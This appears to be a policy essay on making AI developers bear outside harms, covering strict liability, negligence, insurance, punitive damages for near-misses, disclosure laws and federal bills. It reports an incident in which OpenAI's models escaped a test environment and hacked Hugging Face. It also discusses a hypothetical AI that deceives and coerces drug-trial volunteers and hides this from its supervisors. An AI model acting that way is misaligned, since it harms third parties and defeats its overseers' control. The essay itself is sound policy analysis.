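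Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares AI with climate change to explain the choice between a tax and liability under tort law, which covers lawsuits over wrongful injuries outside a contract. Carbon dioxide suits a tax because each tonne adds a roughly known amount to the danger, officials can measure emissions, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, it is hard to estimate in advance how much one decision by a developer adds to the risk. Weil expects it to be easier to trace the harm afterwards to a particular system and the people who built or used it, though not perfectly.

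Harm would be easiest to trace when a model acts by itself and its developer has the logs. In the railway station attack, the attacker might have consulted three models, and each developer could argue that the decisive instructions came from another. The commuter's family would need the records of those conversations, which SB 53 does not require anyone to publish. A court could order the companies to hand over the records, but only if the family knew whom to sue and the companies had kept them.

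Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts then don't have to decide which precautions were reasonable in a field that few outsiders understand. Strict liability also rewards a developer for discovering a new safeguard, whereas a rule that requires only reasonable care may give it little reward for going beyond established practice.

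Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. One of his reasons is that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. A freely available model that helps some attackers find flaws in software might help many more defenders fix them, and a developer that had to pay for every attack might never release it. Weil would rather subsidize such benefits than let others bear the cost of the attacks.

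### Developers that can't pay

Both kinds of liability weaken when a developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose a developer has $30 billion and the accident would cost outsiders $100 billion. The developer can lose at most $30 billion, so cutting the yearly chance of an accident from 3% to 1% saves it an expected $600 million a year instead of $2 billion. It would still buy the $200 million safeguard. But it would refuse a $700 million safeguard that gave outsiders an expected gain of $2 billion, even with the customers' $50 million.

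Ramakrishnan points out that a negligence rule can give such a company a stronger reason to be careful, because a company that takes reasonable care avoids liability altogether. The table applies this argument to the $30 billion developer, assuming that courts would treat the safeguard as reasonable care.

| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly payments without the safeguard | $900 million | $900 million |
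| Expected yearly payments with it | $300 million | Nothing |
| Yearly saving | $600 million | $900 million |
| Would the developer buy a $700 million safeguard? | No | Yes |

The advantage is limited, because this developer would refuse a $1 billion safeguard under either rule. The $900 million saving also depends on the developer being sure that a court would find its precautions adequate, and a court's decision is hard to predict when the technology is new.

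Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer's investors put up enough money instead. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that insurance policies tended to stop at around $10 billion. A policy of that size would raise the amount at stake in the example from $30 billion to $40 billion, so the $700 million safeguard would save the developer and its insurer a combined $800 million a year.

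Insurance gives a developer a reason to adopt a safeguard only if the insurer knows whether the developer has it and sets the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the developer would be spending its own money to reduce the insurer's losses. Disclosure helps insurers learn which safeguards a developer has, but they also need a record of past accidents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack data on how often losses happen and how large they are. EconoFact reports that the largest AI companies already struggle to buy as much cover as they want.

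Other proposals would draw on money from outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests selling catastrophe bonds to investors and charging each developer a surcharge based on an independent safety rating. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover developers' losses in exchange for a compulsory fee based on each developer's risk. The fee would work much like a Pigouvian tax and would require the same estimates. Trout adds that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks.

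Weil rejects the precedent of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made American nuclear operators buy insurance but limited their liability, leaving the public to bear losses above the limit. If AI developers had a similar limit of $10 billion, the safeguard would save even the richest of them only $200 million a year in damages. Weil thinks such a limit makes sense for compensating victims, but not for preventing a catastrophe that nobody yet knows how to rule out.

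### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could still bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working. Weil proposes charging developers for these risks earlier, when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been much worse. The victims would receive punitive damages on top of compensation for their losses.

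Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million.

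This sum is large enough only if such a warning is certain to occur. If one dangerous release in ten led to such a lawsuit, a developer would pay an average of $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make up the difference, the jury would have to award $20 billion, more than many companies could pay. Weil accepts that his approach works poorly when warnings are unlikely. It may also fail if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones.

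American law would have to change as well. Punitive damages usually require proof of malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks victims of AI could rarely provide. Courts are also reluctant to allow punitive awards many times larger than the compensation, and the $2 billion in his example is 200 times the victims' losses. State courts or legislatures could relax the recklessness requirement, but the limit on the ratio comes partly from the US Constitution.

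A jury would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened, and experts disagree widely about such estimates. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. Juries also don't have to be right each time, because developers will take roughly the right amount of care if they expect awards to match the risk on average.

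OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face looks like a candidate for such damages. Hugging Face could claim for its own losses, and a jury could add a sum for the harm that models escaping from a test might have done to a hospital. The jurors would need to know how the models got out, how much control OpenAI still had and what its staff had thought could happen. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, so a plaintiff would depend on what the company chose to publish and what a court made it hand over.

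### How published documents could prove negligence

A person who sues for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Suppose the commuter's family sues a developer that left out the safeguard. The developer's risk summary shows that it knew its model could help with nerve agents. Its rivals' frameworks show that the safeguard was available and that similar companies used it. If the developer's framework promised the safeguard, the family can also point to a broken promise. Without these documents, the family would have to begin an expensive lawsuit before learning whether it had a case.

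Risk figures could also help prove causation. If the safeguard cut the yearly chance of an attack from 3% to 1%, it would prevent two out of three attacks, and the family could argue that it would more likely than not have prevented this one. A safeguard that cut the chance only from 3% to 2% would prevent one attack in three, so the family would need other evidence. SB 53 does not require developers to publish such figures.

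Dean Ball's (2025) draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, combines disclosure with tort law. Congress would declare that tort law suits a fast-changing technology better than fixed rules or licences. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework describing their tests for catastrophic risks, the results that would make them stop training or releasing a model, and who in the company was responsible. Because coverage depends on spending, the Act would apply to such a developer even if its best models fell below SB 53's computing threshold.

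Developers could redact trade secrets and dangerous details but would have to keep an unredacted copy for five years, which could help someone who sued them. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty to publish. For three years, states could not impose new requirements that developers disclose how they build and release models.

The draft has no clause that makes a framework evidence of negligence. Ball would have courts consider how the developer distributed the model and who controlled the system when the harm occurred, but he would not create a new right to sue or a presumption of fault. The two halves of the bill are still connected, because a jury can compare what a developer did with what it said it would do and with what its rivals were doing, without a regulator having to write the standard in advance.

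Developers can use the same documents to defend themselves. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged role in his death. In its reply, OpenAI cited its published safety scorecard as proof that the model had passed its tests. A long framework full of routine procedures might also impress a jury, even if the procedures do little to reduce the danger.

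More seriously, fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan explains that a company's record of its own investigations can be evidence that the company took care, but can also be evidence that it knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Suppose a written warning would add $10 billion to the damages a developer would owe for an accident that has a 3% chance of happening each year. A developer that did not intend to act on the warning would save an average of $300 million a year by making sure nobody wrote it.

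Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to reverse this incentive. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, a developer's directors could be personally liable if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. Disclosure would make that last rule much easier to apply, since courts could compare a developer's precautions with the safeguards others had published. Ramakrishnan still doubts that changes to liability would be enough, and concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks before any harm occurs, with independent experts or officials to check their work.

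### Estimating the cost of a disaster in advance

Taxes, insurance and Weil's punitive damages all require an estimate of a disaster that hasn't happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying the US government's method for estimating the cost of terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a programme in which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury Department describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers how much they would lose.

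In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a cargo plane full of fuel over data centres in Virginia at about the time a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Treasury officials supply the exact location, the kinds of buildings affected and the length of the cloud failure. Insurers then work out the claims for property damage, lost business and disability, and how much of the total the government would pay. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion.

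All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI version could draw on skills insurers already have, because a chemical attack or a power grid failure does similar damage whether or not AI helped cause it. They also expect the exercise to curb exaggerated fears, since insurers would have to put figures on each scenario.

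Developers' disclosures could make the scenarios more realistic. Officials who read a company's confidential summary of an internal model might learn, months before the model's release, that they should ask about attacks on water systems as well as banks. The answers could help a tax office set a charge or a legislature decide how much insurance to require.

The estimates would cover only the losses insurers would have to pay, so uninsured victims and much of the value of lost lives would need separate figures. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI disaster, unlike most terrorist attacks, could spread around the world and set off other disasters. Because insurers begin by assuming that the attack has happened, they could help to estimate the $100 billion loss in the safeguard example, but not whether the yearly chance of it was 3% or 1%.

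## Whether lawmakers would use the information well and in time

A tax on risk, compulsory insurance and trials before release would need new laws. Supporters of SB 53 hope disclosure will lead to such laws, because lawmakers who know what developers have found can write rules that fit the danger. Some critics doubt that even well-informed lawmakers would write good rules. Others fear that good rules would come too late, or that a disclosure law would take their place.

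### Disclosing first and deciding later

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* for building rules "around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". Experts have not agreed on what counts as dangerous behaviour in a model, so a legislature that wrote a detailed standard now would be guessing. If developers report what their tests find and what goes wrong, lawmakers can write a better standard later.

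Large developers must regularly send California a summary of their internal risks even when nothing has changed, and Reason Foundation recognizes that they could learn to fill in the form without telling officials anything useful. The volume should be manageable, since five developers filing every quarter would send only 20 summaries a year. The state may have more trouble finding staff who can tell a serious summary from an empty one.

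*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate well later. Officials need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and design flexible legal powers. If they start only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

Winter and Bullock would start by collecting information because doing so burdens developers so little. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would have had to email the federal government once every few months. They would then add independent auditors to check whether a company's safety policy was adequate and whether the company followed it.

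They also want an agency to define which models the rules cover, because a definition written into a statute goes out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

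They also suggest if-then rules, which lawmakers pass in advance but which take effect only when a stated event occurs. For example, a legislature could decide now that any developer whose model gives expert help with nerve agents must install a particular safeguard. It would then not have to start a debate after the first such model appeared.

This plan needs much more than SB 53 provides. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments can handle detailed confidential reports securely or make much use of them, so they would have those reports go to a federal agency. They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost. Requiring reports is the cheapest part of the plan, and a legislature would also have to hire people to read them.

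### Why an externality may not justify government action

When an externality leads a market to a bad result, a government would not necessarily produce a better one. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments tend to look no further than the next election, favour small, well-organised groups and compete with other countries. Most victims of human extinction would live outside any given country or be born after its leaders had left office, so he expects leaders to neglect the risk.

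The safeguard example supports this objection. The safeguard is worth $2 billion a year to outsiders, but if they are the 340 million people of the United States, that is about $6 each, and few people would write to Congress over that amount. The safeguard would cost the developer $150 million a year, so the developer could profitably spend tens of millions lobbying against a law that required it. There are too many outsiders to bargain with the developer, and their numbers also make it hard for them to lobby. Those who live abroad or aren't born yet can't vote either.

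The economist John Cochrane also doubts that regulators will foresee the social effects of AI, because they failed to foresee those of earlier technologies, from the printing press to the internet. He argues that they lack the information they need and that the industry may capture them, winning rules that serve companies instead of the public. He adds that rules on what AI may communicate could become censorship. He would rely on competition instead of regulation. But he is mainly writing about democracy and jobs, where society can often see a mistake and correct it.

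In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, James Broughel says regulators should first prove that a problem exists, then define the result they want, list the possible remedies and rank them. Assertions and a few isolated examples don't count as proof, because the problem must be substantial and usually systemic. Broughel also warns that regulation is often the cause of a market failure. Occupational licensing rules, for example, keep out people who would compete with those already in the job.

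Disclosure is useful under Broughel's test because developers hold much of the evidence he wants regulators to have. The test works less well for rare catastrophes, because many people may be dead before there are enough examples to prove a systemic problem. Broughel acknowledges that existential risks may need "more aggressive solutions" than ordinary risks do.

### Replies to the objection

One reader of Tabarrok's post asked why anyone would trust companies with the risk instead, if they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies often look further ahead than politicians do. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's sale price, but a politician about to leave office has no comparable asset to sell.

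The farmer's incentive protects the next owner of the land but not the neighbours. If pesticide drifts onto the field next door, the neighbour's losses don't lower the price of the farm unless a court makes its owner pay. An AI developer's shareholders are in the same position as the farmer. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, and asks whether governments can be relied on to improve them.

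Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know it often misfires, but want to try because they think an unregulated race to AGI would be worse. He compared this to operating on a patient who would probably die without surgery. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that the regulation itself could cause a catastrophe if it led to totalitarian rule or if governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe.

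Their disagreement depends partly on what a failed law would do. Suppose Congress tries to require the safeguard, which would bring society a net gain of $1.85 billion a year. Let *q* be the chance that the law works. If it fails, it produces only $200 million a year of useless paperwork. The attempt is worth making when

*q* × $1.85 billion > (1 − *q*) × $200 million,

which is true if *q* is more than about 10%. Congress could fail nearly nine times out of ten and it would still be right to try. But suppose a failed law also raised the yearly chance of an accident from 3% to 4%, perhaps by shielding careless developers from lawsuits. That would cost another $1.025 billion a year, and Congress would have to succeed about 40% of the time.

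A developer's proposal shows how the second kind of failure might happen. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was weaker than a bill already before Congress and could have made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

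### Does the objection also count against disclosure?

This objection applies less to mandatory disclosure, because officials can order a company to publish its test results without knowing which safeguards work. Kokotajlo thought capture was the most likely outcome of AI regulation, but he still proposed reporting requirements as a minimum. Under his proposal, developers would tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing that their models had the intended goals, so that outside experts could evaluate them.

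Kokotajlo's version relies on the public, but SB 53 sends summaries about internal models to a state office in confidence, so they help only if officials act on them. Companies can also lobby over a disclosure law's definitions, and a narrow definition can leave out the incidents people most need to know about, as SB 53's did with the Hugging Face hack.

If customers, investors and public pressure can't make developers bear most of the harm to outsiders, much of the value of disclosure lies in the laws it makes possible. Anyone who expects future lawmakers to be short-sighted and captured by industry should therefore expect much less from disclosure, which is a further problem for its market-oriented supporters. Disclosed documents could still help victims in court, but legislatures can also change the liability rules.

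### The opposite worry, that disclosure is too little

In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national model. A developer could comply by publishing a framework in which it says it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

ARI wanted a federal law to add independent checks, minimum standards, emergency powers and an agency that could update the rules. Such an agency matters more at the federal level than in California. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can update an outdated law, but Congress can take years to amend one even when most members agree it should.

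Disclosure could also delay stronger law by letting lawmakers feel they have dealt with the problem. New York's RAISE Act offers some support for this fear. The version that ARI praised in 2025 would have required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The version that takes effect in January is much closer to California's disclosure law.

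Congress could have gone further in that direction by blocking state laws in exchange for weak federal ones. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden some state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful overall as written because it overrode so much state law.

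In September, a coalition that included Public Citizen and Consumer Reports asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws, in a letter published by ARI (2026). By December, the bills in Congress included several of these demands.

### Three bills that go beyond disclosure

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

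| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

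Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The center could use those powers to ban fully automated AI research.

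None of the three appears to tax developers for the risk they create. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts could make the developer in the example install its safeguard, by withholding approval or setting a standard. But a developer that met the standard would pay nothing for the remaining 1% yearly chance of an accident, even though that risk costs outsiders an average of $1 billion a year.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers bear more of that cost by holding them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the Hugging Face hack well, since nobody told OpenAI's models to break into another company. It fits the railway station attack less well, because a model that explains how to make a nerve agent has done what its user asked. A court might not treat that answer as an unintended action, and the commuter's family might still have to rely on ordinary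 negligence law.

None of this is certain to become law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and is still a discussion draft. Unless Congress acts within weeks, sponsors of all three will have to start again when a new Congress meets in January.

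### What persuaded the sponsors

These bills are evidence against the fear that lawmakers would settle for disclosure. Just over a year after California passed SB 53, members of Congress were proposing licences and binding standards. Information clearly helped change their minds, but most of it didn't come from SB 53.

Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by complaining that AI developers are left to police themselves even though their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the best-known of those incidents, the Hugging Face hack.

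Other proposals have similar origins. Bullock dates a remarkable change in Washington, especially among Trump administration officials, to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds directly to the July statement by AI company employees, which had more than 1,300 signatures when the Office of Rep. Whitesides described the bill. Both the announcement and the statement were voluntary.

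It is too early to judge whether mandatory reports are useful to lawmakers. California's legislature will not receive its first combined report on incidents until 2027, and the confidential filings may have influenced officials who can't discuss them. Still, Congress's record in 2026 suggests that frightening events move it more than routine filings do. Several bills would require more evidence from such events. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would make developers report incidents and preserve forensic records so that, as Rep. Lieu's office put it, "we actually learn from failures".

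Congress has also considered a policy of disclosing first and deciding later. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would set up a federal testing programme to give lawmakers "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later oversight. Congress hasn't passed it, so more than a year of possible evidence has gone uncollected.

### How long it takes to turn a warning into a rule

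Information can lead to laws that protect outsiders, but only after several slow steps. The dates below are real up to December 2026, and later dates assume that Congress passes the SAFE AI Act unusually quickly.

| Step | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 |
| Warning | OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face | July 2026 |
| Debate | Sponsors publish the text of the SAFE AI Act | December 2026 |
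| Enactment | The act becomes law (assumed) | June 2027 |
| Start | Most of the act takes effect, 18 months later | December 2028 |

About three years pass between the first reports and the new rules. If the developer in the example goes without its safeguard for that long, the chance of an accident is about 9%, compared with 3% if it had installed the safeguard at the start. The delay costs outsiders $6 billion on average.

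A warning protects people only if it comes far enough ahead of the disaster. On these dates, the new rules could prevent only a disaster that came at least about 29 months after the hack. AI is moving faster than that. OpenAI gave a released model its first "High" rating for cybersecurity in February 2026, and about six months later it announced that an unreleased model had reached a critical threshold. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem.

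Congress can shorten the process by granting powers before anyone needs them. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed. A confidential report could then lead to action within days, because officials wouldn't need another law. An if-then rule would work similarly. The executive branch can also move faster than Congress. For instance, the White House's new AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

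### Disasters that leave time to learn

The delay matters less when society can recover from an accident and prevent the next one. The right-to-know law that Congress passed after the Bhopal gas leak came too late for the people who died but could still help people living near other plants. A nerve agent attack that killed 60 people could lead to better rules in the same way.

Lawmakers could not respond after human extinction, and they might be unable to enforce rules after people had permanently lost control of AI. They can learn about these risks only from smaller failures and from tests, and neither is sure to come in time. For example, a developer might detect and stop an early model that breaks into a company, but a later model might escape in a way that nobody had thought to test. The break-in would still give lawmakers useful evidence, but if they waited for such an escape before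 acting, it would be too late.

The risk of an irreversible AI disaster strongly favors acting early, but regulation could also do lasting harm. Ngo fears that some kinds of regulation could lead to totalitarian rule, which could also be very hard to undo. Winter and Bullock warn that governments find it difficult and costly to change course once they commit to any way of regulating. A short halt that expires unless lawmakers renew it is easier to correct than a permanent agency with control over AI research.

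Delay can also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, Matthew Barnett pointed out that about 0.7% of people die each year. He argued that a one-year pause would therefore have to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least roughly 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Kokotajlo thought a pause at about the time developers reached AGI would improve the odds by more than ten points. Barnett thought 0.7 points was plausible but was sceptical of people's explanations of how a pause would make AI safer.
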